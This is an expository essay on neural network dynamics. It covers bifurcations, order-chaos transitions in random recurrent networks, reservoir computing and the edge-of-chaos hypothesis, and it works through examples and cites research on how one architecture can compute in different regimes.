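# Whether one neural architecture can compute in different regimes, and what that means for predicting capability

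## What stays fixed, what changes, and what counts as a different regime

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result on. The network's architecture is the types of unit it has, how many there are and which may connect to which. Training normally keeps the architecture fixed and changes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, and the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so a unit's output can return to it later as input.

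A common view in machine learning is that architecture determines what a network can compute, and there is serious evidence for it. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test whether the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them, could predict success. They trained each model on short sequences and tested it on longer ones. Plain recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, failed to generalise on anything above the lowest level. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gated memory cells, also managed tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape of memory generalised higher up. For some architectures, more data and longer training did not improve generalisation, even when the model fitted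 its training examples perfectly.

The opposing thesis is that architecture limits a network's computation but doesn't fully determine it. The same network may compute in qualitatively different ways depending on its gains (how steeply a unit's output rises with its input), its inputs, its starting state and how long it runs. Chen (2025), in *Dynamical Alignment*, makes the strongest version of this claim, that a fixed structure has fundamentally different computational modes and the dynamics of the input select among them, like software on fixed hardware. The evidence for the thesis comes from random, spiking, trained and biological networks and from large language models.

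The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Delétang and colleagues trained new weights for each task but ran every model the same way, without feeding its output back as input. Their result therefore concerns what training can find within an architecture when models are run that way. Whether a given network would behave differently under other conditions is a separate question, and interpreting any experiment on it requires knowing what the experimenters held fixed.

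### A network as a dynamical system

A recurrent network is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule determines its next state from its present one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the rule as x(t) = F(x(t−1), u(t), θ). Here x is the state, the activity of all units at one moment; u is the input; and θ stands for the parameters (the weights and biases). In continuous-time models, the rule instead gives the rate at which the state changes.

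When the parameters and input are held constant, the network's state usually moves towards a particular state or set of states, called an attractor. The simplest attractor is a fixed point, where activity stays constant. Others are cycles, where activity repeats, and chaotic attractors, where it never repeats. A network can have several attractors at once, each with a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it.

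To test whether a fixed point attracts, we can change the state slightly and work out whether the change shrinks or grows. A broader test is to run two copies of the system from almost identical states and watch whether they stay together. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the oldest idea in the study of chaos. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which the copies separate or converge. A positive exponent means that tiny differences grow, as they do in chaos, and a negative one means that they die out.

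A bifurcation is a qualitative change in these dynamics, such as the loss of an attractor, at a particular value of a control parameter. Between bifurcations the network stays in one regime, where changing the parameter alters the behaviour quantitatively but not qualitatively. *Beyond DSA* (2026) uses a strict version of this idea, topological conjugacy, as its criterion for whether two systems compute in the same way. Two systems are topologically conjugate when a continuous relabelling of states turns the rule of one into the rule of the other.

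Attractors are defined for a fixed rule, so they are harder to apply when a network's input changes. Pascanu and colleagues handle this by treating the input as part of the rule, so that each new input gives the network a new rule. The attractors of the current rule show where the state is heading at that moment, though it may never reach them.

### One unit, one weight, two regimes

A single unit connected to itself is enough to show a change of regime. Let its activity x obey

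x′ = −x + tanh(2x + b)

where x′ is the rate of change of x. The term −x makes activity decay. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, the weight of the unit's connection to itself is 2, and b is the bias. The weight stays at 2 throughout.

Activity rests where x′ = 0, which means x = tanh(2x + b). At b = 0 this equation has three solutions, at 0 and near +0.96 and −0.96. The derivative of the right-hand side of the rule is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x + b)), which simplifies to 1 − 2x² at a fixed point because tanh(2x + b) equals x there. Small disturbances grow if this value is positive and shrink if it is negative. At x = 0 it is +1, so the unit cannot rest there for long. At ±0.96 it is about −0.83, which is also the Lyapunov exponent of a unit resting in either state. A unit that starts slightly above zero climbs to +0.96, and one that starts slightly below falls to −0.96.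 Because it stays in whichever state it reaches, the unit stores one bit.

Now raise the bias. At b = 0.3 there are still two stable states, near −0.91 and +0.98, but the unstable point between them has moved from 0 to about −0.31. The lower stable state and the unstable point approach each other as b grows, and they meet where disturbances neither grow nor shrink:

1 − 2x² = 0, so x = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707

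Solving x = tanh(2x + b) for the bias gives b = artanh(x) − 2x. At this value of x,

b = √2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 1.414 − 0.881 = 0.533

The lower state disappears above b = 0.533, and by symmetry the upper state disappears below b = −0.533. Each disappearance is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish. In the strict sense, the unit is in the same regime at b = 0 and b = 0.3, and in a different one at b = 0.6.

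An independent formula from Beer (2021), *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the same answer. It gives the bifurcation points of a single unit with a logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1. Converting to that curve changes the weight from 2 to 8 and the bias from b to 2b − 4. The formula then gives bifurcations at bias values of −5.07 and −2.93, which convert back to b = ±0.53.

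Suppose the unit stores a bit by resting at −0.96, and the bias then jumps to 0.6. Its activity rises slowly, especially near where the lost state used to be, and takes about 11 units of time to cross zero, so a short run just past the bifurcation may still look like memory. At b = 1, the crossing takes about 2 units. Once the activity has crossed zero, the unit settles at +0.96 when the bias returns to 0, and the original bit cannot be recovered from its activity.

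Quantities other than bias can also do this. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) presents a neuron model in which the strength of a feedback term determines whether the neuron has one stable state or two.

Changing the bias has the same effect as adding a constant input, because the two enter the equation in the same place and only their sum affects the dynamics. *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks* (Beer and Daniels, 2010) calls the distinction "merely semantic". A brief input pulse of 0.6 can write a bit into the unit if it lasts long enough, but the same input left on permanently prevents it from storing one. Whether changing the sum of bias and input counts as reconfiguring the network or as giving it data depends on where one draws the boundary of the network.

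### Three comparisons

Experiments on the thesis fall into three groups according to what they hold fixed.

In an *architecture-fixed comparison*, the architecture stays the same but the weights differ. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 10,000 two-unit networks from random starting weights to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in 10 units of time. Some trained networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a cycle that passed near it, and some only passed through the target on the way back to zero. Architecture and task together therefore did not determine the mechanism. Such results are evidence against inferring a mechanism from an architecture, but they don't show whether any one trained network could switch to another's method.

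Arguments about the brain often have this form too. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory*, an essay on bifurcations in neuroscience, proposes that visual and prefrontal cortex may share one circuit plan, with stronger recurrent excitation giving prefrontal cortex the self-sustaining activity that working memory needs. Stronger excitation means different weights, so the proposal concerns two circuits of the same design and does not show a single circuit changing its regime.

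A *weights-fixed comparison* keeps the weights and changes only biases, gains or thresholds, as in the one-unit example. It can show that a few adjustments let the same connections serve different uses. But giving every connection its own gain amounts to changing the weights. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) did this in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*. They built a model on the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain and trained it on visual tasks, keeping the wiring fixed but adjusting a separate gain on each existing connection. Most of their results are therefore architecture-fixed comparisons, despite the paper's title. One result comes closer to testing structure alone, because the model used the measured synapse counts with no training. It told blue circles from yellow ones with 92% accuracy.

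In a *fully fixed comparison*, every parameter stays the same, and only the input, the starting state, random sampling or the number of steps changes. For example, in *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer*, Flynn (2020) trained a reservoir computer to imitate several chaotic systems with a single set of weights, and the starting state determined which system it imitated. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay untrained while training fits only a readout from it. *Exploring the origins of switching dynamics in a multifunctional reservoir computer* (2024) explains that each task has its own attractor, and the network performs the task whose basin of attraction it starts in.

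Such a switch does not require a bifurcation. Pascanu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Kenji Doya's earlier work, a single unit with a fixed weight of 5 and an adjustable bias. Only two values of the bias are bifurcation points, but a small push can move the state from one basin into the other across a range of values between them. A fully fixed comparison can therefore reveal coexisting behaviours in a network whose rule never changes.

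### Is the thesis trivial?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still find it unremarkable. An ordinary computer has fixed hardware and runs any program, and nobody concludes that hardware is unimportant or that programs are mysterious. The comparison applies literally to neural networks. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that one transformer of finite size, with fixed weights, can compute every computable function given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program for a simple two-tape machine, and the transformer runs it by writing each step as text and reading the text back, a form of chain of thought.

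The theorem requires that the chain of thought be allowed to grow with the length of the computation, that arithmetic be exact, and that the number of bits of precision grow with the logarithm of input length plus running time. Qiu and colleagues also designed the weights for the purpose, so the theorem does not establish that training would produce such a network. Under those conditions, the same network can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt, but this result tells us very little about any particular network.

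The sceptic's second argument is that, for a given architecture, parameters, state and input together determine what a deterministic network does next. If behaviour varies while the architecture stays the same, then the parameters, state or input must have varied.

A third argument comes from philosophy. The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?* discusses the doctrine that every physical system performs almost any computation, so that a piece of the Berlin Wall implements a word processor. The doctrine follows if any mapping from computational steps to physical states is allowed. Most philosophers of computation reject it because it would make the claim that something computes trivial. Experimenters face the same problem if they decode the activity differently in each condition, because they can then find a new computation in each. The one-unit example avoids this because its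 readout, the sign of x, never changes.

These arguments succeed against the bare thesis, but they leave three empirical questions open: how large a network's repertoire is, what selects from it, and how much of this an observer could predict from the network's structure. All three have exact answers for the single unit.

| What an observer knows | What follows under constant input |
|---|---|
| One tanh unit with a connection to itself, in continuous time | Activity always settles, and there are never more than two stable states |
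| The weight is 2 | Two stable states if the bias lies between −0.53 and +0.53, otherwise one |
| The bias is 0 | The stable states are −0.96 and +0.96 |
| The starting state is above or below 0 | Which of the two states the unit reaches |

In the first row, the architecture rules out oscillation and chaos, but it doesn't determine whether the unit has a memory. Even when the weight is known, the answer depends on the bias. If the bias were equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the unit would store a bit about 27% of the time. Beer and Daniels extended this kind of calculation to networks of any size. They calculated the probability that a given number of units remain free to vary in the long run, instead of being stuck on or off, when weights and biases are drawn from chosen ranges.

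A network can also store several behaviours without being able to switch between them on cue. Martinuzzi and Kantz (2026), in *Storage and selection of multiple chaotic attractors in minimal reservoir computers*, tested ten very simple wiring patterns on all 28 pairs drawn from eight chaotic systems. The networks could often reproduce both systems of a pair, but they typically failed to switch from one to the other on an external cue. The storage test was more lenient, because the network ran both systems side by side and never had to select one. Even so, a rich repertoire does not guarantee that each behaviour in it can be called up at will. No wiring pattern consistently beat the others on either test, so wiring predicted little about performance among these ten designs. Flynn's reservoir also had attractors with no counterpart in the training data.

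### Four signs of a different regime

If it is easy to get different behaviour from a network, a claim that the network has entered a different regime needs more specific evidence. Four separate signs would support such a claim, and a network may show one without the others.

*An abrupt change.* As a control parameter changes steadily, the activity jumps or changes trend at a particular parameter value. In the single unit, slowly raising the bias b moves the lower resting state gradually up to −0.71, and at b = 0.53 the activity jumps to +0.99. The change should appear in the activity itself, because a pass-or-fail score can jump even when all the underlying quantities change smoothly.

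Under identical present conditions, the network behaves differently depending on its history. As the single unit's bias rises slowly from −1 to 1, its activity jumps up at +0.53, but when the bias falls again, the activity doesn't jump down until −0.53. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) reports this kind of loop, called hysteresis, in a related one-neuron model with its weight fixed at 3. Not every bifurcation produces a loop, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that no bifurcation occurred.

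Outputs alone can wrongly suggest that two networks share an internal mechanism, or that they don't. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two networks of four noisy units, one recurrent and one a simple chain. Measured two steps after the input, their input-output behaviour is identical from all 16 starting states. Yet φ, a measure of how far a network works as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Measuring after one step or three would have shown a difference in behaviour. Turner and colleagues likewise found that networks with similar training performance diverged on inputs outside the training range. Scores of similarity between two networks' dynamics can also mislead. *Beyond DSA* argues that for one widely used score, neither a small distance nor a large one settles whether two systems compute in the same way.

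*A different class of solvable problems.* This sign is the most demanding and the most directly relevant to the findings of Delétang and colleagues. A change of conditions must make a family of problems solvable at every length when it wasn't before. For example, the single unit can hold a bit over an arbitrarily long delay at b = 0, but not at b = 0.6, where all starting states eventually lead to the same place. In larger networks, the claim needs a proof, or at least tests on problems much longer than those used in training.

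A higher score alone does not show that a network has entered a different regime. In *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks of 60 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, could distinguish a spoken "five" from a spoken "nine". The networks ran on a chip with fixed connections, while a separate trained program used the input and the network's activity to reset a few shared gains every 40 milliseconds. Average accuracy over five such networks rose from 71.4% to 88.6%. Freezing the gains at their average values lowered accuracy by 18.8 percentage points, and replaying gains computed for a different recording lowered it by 14.1, which suggests that the trained system relied on gains suited to the current input. But retraining only the readout, without changing the gains, raised accuracy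 to 83.9%, and with only five networks the difference between this and 88.6% was not statistically significant. Because all of these measurements are accuracies, they don't show whether the gains moved the network into a new regime or improved its performance in the old one.

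## Coupling strength: settled and chaotic activity in random recurrent networks

The single unit in the previous section could settle into one state or another, but it could never become chaotic. Large recurrent networks can, and the simplest control parameter for them is the overall strength of their connections. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, analysed a network of N units with random connections. In a standard form of their model, the activity x_i of unit i obeys

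x_i′ = −x_i + g Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

where J_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. Each J_ij is an independent random number with mean zero and variance 1/N, and it keeps its value throughout. The coupling strength g multiplies all the weights at once. The network receives no input, so a state with every unit at zero is always a fixed point.

Sompolinsky and colleagues predicted that such a network settles when g is below a critical value and becomes chaotic above it. With the weights scaled as above, the critical value is 1, and the theory is exact in the limit of infinitely many units. As *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) summarises the result, activity decays to zero below this value, while above it the zero state is unstable and the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive.

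### Why the change comes at g = 1

The theory replaces the many random signals that reach a unit with Gaussian noise whose statistics must match the activity that produces it. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives the full derivation, but a shorter argument covers g < 1. Let Δ be the average of x² across the units. Because the weights are independent and have variance 1/N, the average square of the summed signal reaching a unit is g² times the average of tanh²(x). This is at most g²Δ, since tanh(x) is never further from zero than x. The decay term −x smooths the signal and cannot enlarge it. Lasting activity would therefore require Δ ≤ g²Δ, which is possible for g < 1 only if Δ = 0.

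Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so whether small disturbances grow depends on the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches activity along particular directions. In a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. Multiplying the matrix by g expands the disc to radius g, and the decay term shifts it left by 1. A direction is unstable if its shifted eigenvalue has a positive real part, which can happen only if g > 1.

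Many directions become unstable at almost the same coupling strength. The share of the disc's area to the right of zero gives the fraction of unstable directions, which is about 1.6% at g = 1.1 and about 11% at g = 1.5, or roughly 16 and 110 directions in a network of 1,000 units. The single unit with a self-connection of 2 had only one direction to move in, so it climbed or fell until it reached a new resting state. In a large random network, many growing patterns of activity interact through the curved tanh function and don't settle.

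Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, found an explosion in the number of equilibria near the transition to chaos. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) reports that they argued this growth in complexity follows the same law as the Lyapunov exponent close to the transition, but only conjectured that the match continues further away.

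This result depends on the shape of the units' response and the size of the network. The argument for g < 1 used the fact that tanh(x) is closer to zero than x. Chaos sets in gradually with tanh units, but *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that it sets in abruptly with some other response curves. The sharp boundary also applies only to infinite networks. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* points out that finite ones can pass through intermediate regimes between a fixed point and chaos. For a particular small network, g = 1 is therefore only a guide, and the regime has to be measured.

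### Raising the gain without rewiring

Increasing g looks like a change to every weight, but a change in the units' gain has exactly the same effect. Suppose the weights stay at J_ij and each unit instead has a response curve of steepness g:

h_i′ = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(g h_j)

Now define x_i = g h_i and multiply both sides by g. The result is

x_i′ = −x_i + g Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

which is the original equation. The outputs match too, since tanh(g h_j) equals tanh(x_j). Doubling every unit's gain therefore does the same thing as doubling all N² weights. Doyon, Cessac and colleagues (1992), in *Destabilization and Route to Chaos in Neural Networks with Random Connectivity*, similarly combined the variance of the weights and the slope of the response curve into a single bifurcation parameter for sparsely connected networks.

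The order-chaos transition can therefore count as a comparison with fixed weights or with a fixed architecture, depending on which parameter the experimenter adjusts. Either way, changing one number can move the network from rest to chaos without adding or removing connections or changing their relative strengths.

Raising the gain is equivalent to scaling the recurrent weights only when the network receives no input. If an input u_i enters the second equation, the change of variable turns it into g u_i, so a higher gain strengthens the input as well as the recurrent connections.

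### Computing with an untrained network

A network whose activity decays to zero or wanders chaotically isn't yet computing anything useful. Reservoir computing is a way to test what such a network could contribute to a computation. The internal connections are usually random, and training fits only the readout, which takes a weighted sum of the units' activities. Jalan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the experimenter rescales the weight matrix to a chosen spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue), records the network's states as the input runs, and fits the readout by a form of linear regression.

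A weighted sum cannot store past inputs or combine them nonlinearly, so the network has to do both. Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues (2024) note in *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox* that fixing the internal connections removes a confounder, because training cannot reshape the network to suit the task. This makes the method useful for studying what a regime contributes, although the readout still differs from task to task.

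A useful reservoir needs *fading memory* and *separation*. Fading memory means that the network's present state depends on recent inputs and not on the distant past or the starting state, so two copies that start differently but receive the same input must converge. Separation means that input streams that differed in the past leave the network in different states, so a readout can respond to them differently. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, describe the two properties as antagonistic. Strongly ordered networks have fading memory but separate inputs weakly, while chaotic networks separate inputs well but also amplify differences in the starting state.

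Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the best compromise in networks of threshold units, which output +1 if their total input is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Their example networks had 250 units, each with four incoming connections. If one unit's output flips, the change reaches four other units on average. The boundary between order and chaos is where each of these flips with a probability of one quarter, so that one flip causes one more on average. The difference spreads if the probability is higher and dies out if it is lower.

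The task was delayed three-bit parity. The network received a stream of random bits, and the readout had to determine whether three consecutive past inputs contained an odd number of high bits. A weighted sum of the bits cannot compute parity, so the network had to both retain the bits and combine them nonlinearly. Legenstein and Maass report that performance summed over all delays was highest close to the boundary, as was a measure of separation that subtracted the effect of different starting states from the effect of different inputs.

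In *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein found the same peak with five and ten connections per unit, and also when they averaged performance over 50 random Boolean functions of the last five bits. They then let the networks adjust themselves using a local rule that estimated how readily each unit's output would flip and multiplied all its incoming weights by a factor slightly above or below 1. Networks that began deep in the chaotic or ordered regime moved to the boundary, and their parity performance rose to that of networks built there from the start. Because the rule never changed the signs of the weights or the relative strengths of the weights entering a unit, this result is good evidence that coupling strength alone can determine whether a wiring diagram is useful for a task.

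### Separating inputs and generalising across them

Legenstein and Maass (2007) measured the two opposing effects directly in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, which makes it clearer why performance should peak there. They simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons, a fifth of them inhibitory. They tested 90 combinations of the typical reach of the connections and the overall strength of the synapses, and drew 20 random circuits for each.

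Each input was a noisy version of one of 80 patterns, each made up of four 200-millisecond spike trains. The noise shifted individual spikes by about 10 milliseconds. The experimenters divided the patterns arbitrarily into two classes, trained a linear readout on 2,000 examples and tested it on 500 more. To do well, a circuit had to respond differently to different patterns but similarly to noisy versions of the same pattern.

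To measure separation, they presented 500 different patterns, recorded the circuit's state after each and calculated how many of the 500 states were linearly independent. This number, the rank of the matrix of states, is how many independent choices a linear readout has in assigning outputs to inputs, so a higher rank means better separation.

They then repeated the calculation with 500 noisy versions of only four patterns. Here a high rank is bad, because it means that the circuit turns noise into differences that the readout can fit as if they were signal. Legenstein and Maass proved that if the rank is r, the readout's VC dimension, a standard measure of how freely a learning system can fit arbitrary labels, is r or r + 1. For a given amount of training data, a higher VC dimension gives a weaker guarantee that performance will carry over to new examples.

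Both ranks increased as connections became longer and stronger. Circuits with weak, short-range connections produced too few distinct states, and those with strong, long-range connections generalised poorly. Subtracting the second rank from the first predicted quite well where classification would succeed, although the authors had no theoretical justification for simple subtraction. They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent by delaying a single input spike by half a millisecond and tracking the effect. The line where the exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance.

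### A fixed budget of computation

The rank of a set of states cannot exceed the number of variables a readout can observe. Dambre, Verstraeten and colleagues (2012), in *Information processing capacity of dynamical systems*, turned this kind of limit into a general theorem. For any target function of the past inputs, they define a capacity that ranges from 0, if the best linear readout recovers nothing of the target, to 1, if it reproduces the target perfectly. *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity* writes this capacity as one minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the mean square of the target.

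According to the theorem, the capacities for a complete set of target functions that are uncorrelated with one another add up to at most the number of linearly independent state variables. The total equals that number if the system has fading memory.

The reason is geometric. Over a long run, each signal is a vector with one entry per time step. Let e_1, …, e_N be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span everything a linear readout of N independent variables can produce. Let y_1, y_2, … be the target functions, also perpendicular and of length 1. The capacity for a target is the squared length of its projection onto the readout's space, so

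total capacity = Σ_k Σ_n (e_n · y_k)² = Σ_n Σ_k (e_n · y_k)² ≤ Σ_n 1 = N

The inequality holds because the squared components of a vector of length 1 along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. They add up to exactly 1 when the vector depends only on past inputs, as it does in a system with fading memory.

In a network with 100 linearly independent variables and a single stream of random inputs, recalling one past input exactly uses one unit of capacity. So does computing the square of one input or the product of two, after removing the part that simpler functions already predict. The last d inputs give d linear functions and d(d + 1)/2 squares and products.

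| What the readout recovers perfectly | Capacity required | Possible with 100 variables? |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 inputs | 100 | Yes, with nothing left over |
| The last 12 inputs and all their squares and products | 12 + 78 = 90 | Yes, with 10 left over |
| The last 13 inputs and all their squares and products | 13 + 91 = 104 | No |
| The last 100 inputs and one product | 101 | No |

The theorem permits the allocations marked "yes" but does not guarantee a given network can reach them. Changing the gain can move a network from one allocation towards another. When signals are small, tanh is almost a straight line, so most of the capacity goes to linear memory. Larger signals reach the curved part of the function, and capacity shifts to nonlinear combinations. Dambre and colleagues found this trade-off between memory and nonlinearity in three very different simulated systems, including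 a recurrent neural network.

Chaos can also reduce a network's capacity, because part of the variation in its state then comes from the starting conditions rather than from past inputs. If past inputs accounted for 60% of the variance along each of the 100 dimensions, the total capacity would be 60.

The theorem gives a precise version of the thesis that architecture limits computation without fully determining it. The number of units limits the network's total capacity, and the regime affects how much of that capacity the network uses and for which functions. A change of regime can still let a network succeed at a task it previously failed, because the task may depend on only a few functions. The bound applies only to linear readouts. A nonlinear readout could compute products of stored inputs itself, so the network would have to compute less.

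### Is the edge of chaos always best?

Bertschinger and Natschläger concluded from their parity experiments that such networks can perform complex computations on time series only near the boundary. The broader idea that computation is best at the "edge of chaos" is older, and so is the main objection to it. Legenstein and Maass recount a dispute over cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by the same local rule. In 1988 Norman Packard used simulated evolution to find rules that could determine whether most cells started as 1s or 0s. His successful rules clustered near the transitions between order and chaos. When Melanie Mitchell and colleagues ran similar simulations in 1993, the evolved rules lay well away from the transitions. They argued that where the best rules lie depends on the task. The majority task treats 0s and 1s symmetrically, so it favours rules that do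 the same, whether or not those rules are near a transition.

Spiking circuits show the same dependence on the task. Legenstein and Maass kept the connection statistics of 135-neuron circuits the same and varied the neurons' electrical resistance, background current and noise across 13 settings. The settings imitated two states of living cortex, a quieter "DOWN" state and a more active "UP" state. Some settings suited classifying spike patterns, and others suited classifying firing rates. Since a single boundary can mark the best region for at most one of these tasks, Legenstein and Maass rejected it as a universal predictor. They added that a boundary does not show how far a region of good performance extends or why performance is good there.

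Some support for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis comes from studies that never measured task performance. In *Weight statistics controls dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Krauss, Schuster and colleagues (2019) varied the balance between excitatory and inhibitory connections in random networks. As the balance moved towards excitation, activity went from oscillation through chaos to fixed points, and these three regimes became distinct only in networks of at least 100 neurons. They concluded that networks can process information only at the borders of chaos, but they based this on the variety of activity there, as measured by Lyapunov exponents, cycle lengths and correlations.

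Several of the same researchers later added a task. In *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) mapped the regimes of 50-neuron networks and trained a readout to produce one of two short output sequences after a matching input. On their accuracy scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that the typical error is as large as the spread of the target values. Accuracy was close to 1 both throughout the quiet regime and at the edges of chaos, so the edges had no clear advantage. It fell considerably in the chaotic regime and where strong coupling pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their response curves. The task was easy, with two possible inputs and outputs only two steps long. It demanded much less memory and nonlinearity than delayed parity, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one for harder tasks.

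Metzner and colleagues also changed how they arranged the weights. Accuracy improved when they made each neuron mostly excitatory or mostly inhibitory, as in the brain, and fell when pairs of neurons had matching connections in both directions. Concentrating the strong weights in a few blocks had the largest effect, raising accuracy to high levels across almost the whole map. But the blocks also calmed the activity in what had been the chaotic region, so this result does not show that the networks computed well while chaotic. With 50 neurons and blocks of ten, only two or three of the 25 blocks were strong on average. Few strong connections could then have formed loops, so weaker feedback may explain part of the benefit.

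Wiring can determine which regime a network enters as its coupling increases. Giannakakis, Buendía and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities*, divided networks into modules and separately varied how much excitatory and inhibitory neurons connected within their own module. They held overall connection density constant and kept excitation and inhibition balanced.

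When excitation was much more modular than inhibition, one eigenvalue of the weight matrix lay far outside the disc formed by the others. As the overall coupling increased, that eigenvalue alone became unstable, and the network went from one stable state to two, much like the single unit. Otherwise, the whole disc reached the threshold of instability together, and the network became chaotic. The study identified four regimes: two with a single stable state, which differed in how much activity varied between neurons, one with two stable states, and one with chaos.

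Giannakakis and colleagues then used the networks as reservoirs to predict the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. After training, each prediction from the readout became the next input, so the network continued the series by itself. They measured how long the predictions stayed close to the true trajectory and how well the distribution of predicted values matched the true one, taking the median of 500 runs. Full chaos hurt performance on both measures. The regime with one stable state and varied activity performed well throughout. The best results came in the regime with two stable states, near the point where all four regimes met, rather than at the edge of chaos. The pattern was similar for three other chaotic systems.

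These results still favour networks near a boundary, but a different boundary. Its exact location is uncertain because the theory describes infinite networks without input, while the experiments used small networks with input. A separate search for 300-unit networks that could reproduce four chaotic systems at once found two distinct good designs. One combined strong coupling with highly modular excitation in the regime with two stable states. The other had weak coupling, little modularity and a single stable state.

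The edge of chaos is therefore not always best. The evidence suggests that unstructured random networks tend to perform best near the onset of chaos on tasks that need both memory and nonlinear combination. Easier tasks can succeed far into the ordered regime, and structured wiring can create a better operating point elsewhere. Strong chaos hurt performance in all of these experiments that tested it on a task.

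### Coupling strength and the style of learning

Coupling strength also affects how a network learns when training changes its internal weights. In "rich" learning, training substantially reshapes the network's internal activity to suit the task. In "lazy" learning, the internal weights change little, and the network relies more on the varied activity it had from the start. A reservoir is the extreme case of lazy learning, since its internal weights don't change at all.

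In *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 198 recurrent units to recognise handwritten digits shown one row of pixels at a time, varying the initial coupling strength from 0.5 to 5. Networks that started below the transition to chaos learned richer, lower-dimensional solutions, while those that started above it learned lazier, higher-dimensional ones. Accuracy after 100 passes through the training data peaked at the transition. Just beyond it, accuracy remained high and learning was faster, but the trained networks were more sensitive to noise. Accuracy fell sharply when the initial coupling was much stronger.

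Changes in the internal weights shrank smoothly as the initial coupling increased, so the measurements support a less sharp division between rich and lazy learning than the word "separates" in the title suggests. Mastrovito and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Training also moved the networks' Lyapunov exponents towards zero, so a network's regime before training does not reliably indicate its regime afterwards.

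## Input strength: criticality and task difficulty in spiking networks

Coupling strength determines whether activity in a random network settles or becomes chaotic when the network receives no input. Input strength is a second control parameter, which an experimenter can vary without changing any weight or gain. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (*Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2009) showed that input alone can remove chaos from a network that is chaotic without it.

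The simulated network had 1,000 units much like those of Sompolinsky and colleagues, with a coupling strength of 1.5. Each unit received an oscillating input I cos(ωt + θ_i). The amplitude I and the frequency were the same for all units, but the phases θ_i were random, so the inputs did not rise and fall together. Without input, the activity was chaotic. At an amplitude of 0.04 and a frequency of 4 Hz, each unit followed the oscillation with chaotic fluctuations on top. At an amplitude of 0.2, the fluctuations vanished and the activity became periodic. The network stayed the same throughout, and only the input changed. For large networks, the theory predicts a specific amplitude at which the activity changes from chaotic to periodic.

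A simpler case, in which the input is constant but differs from unit to unit, gives part of the reason. A small disturbance passes through each unit in proportion to the slope of the unit's response curve, which is steepest at zero. Input that pushes units away from zero therefore weakens the feedback. In a large random network, a resting state is stable if

g² × (average squared slope) < 1

At g = 1.5, the average squared slope must fall below about 0.44. This average is 1 when every unit rests at zero, so the input has to flatten the average response considerably but doesn't have to saturate the units.

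When the input oscillates, its frequency matters too. At an amplitude of 0.2, Rajan and colleagues found no chaos between 3 and 7 Hz, but chaos remained at lower and higher frequencies. At 20 Hz, suppressing the chaos took an amplitude of 0.44. The size of the units' response to the oscillation rose steadily with the input on both sides of the transition, so an observer who measured only the average response to a stimulus would have missed the change of regime.

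Strong input does not always suppress chaos. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that input cannot suppress chaos at any strength if it reaches too small a fraction of the units. The minimum fraction needed depends only on how strong the chaos is without input. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) reports that in networks where strong inhibition cancels strong excitation, input shared by all units must be much stronger to suppress chaos than input that differs between units. This is because the inhibition cancels most of the shared input.

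### Spiking neurons and their activity states

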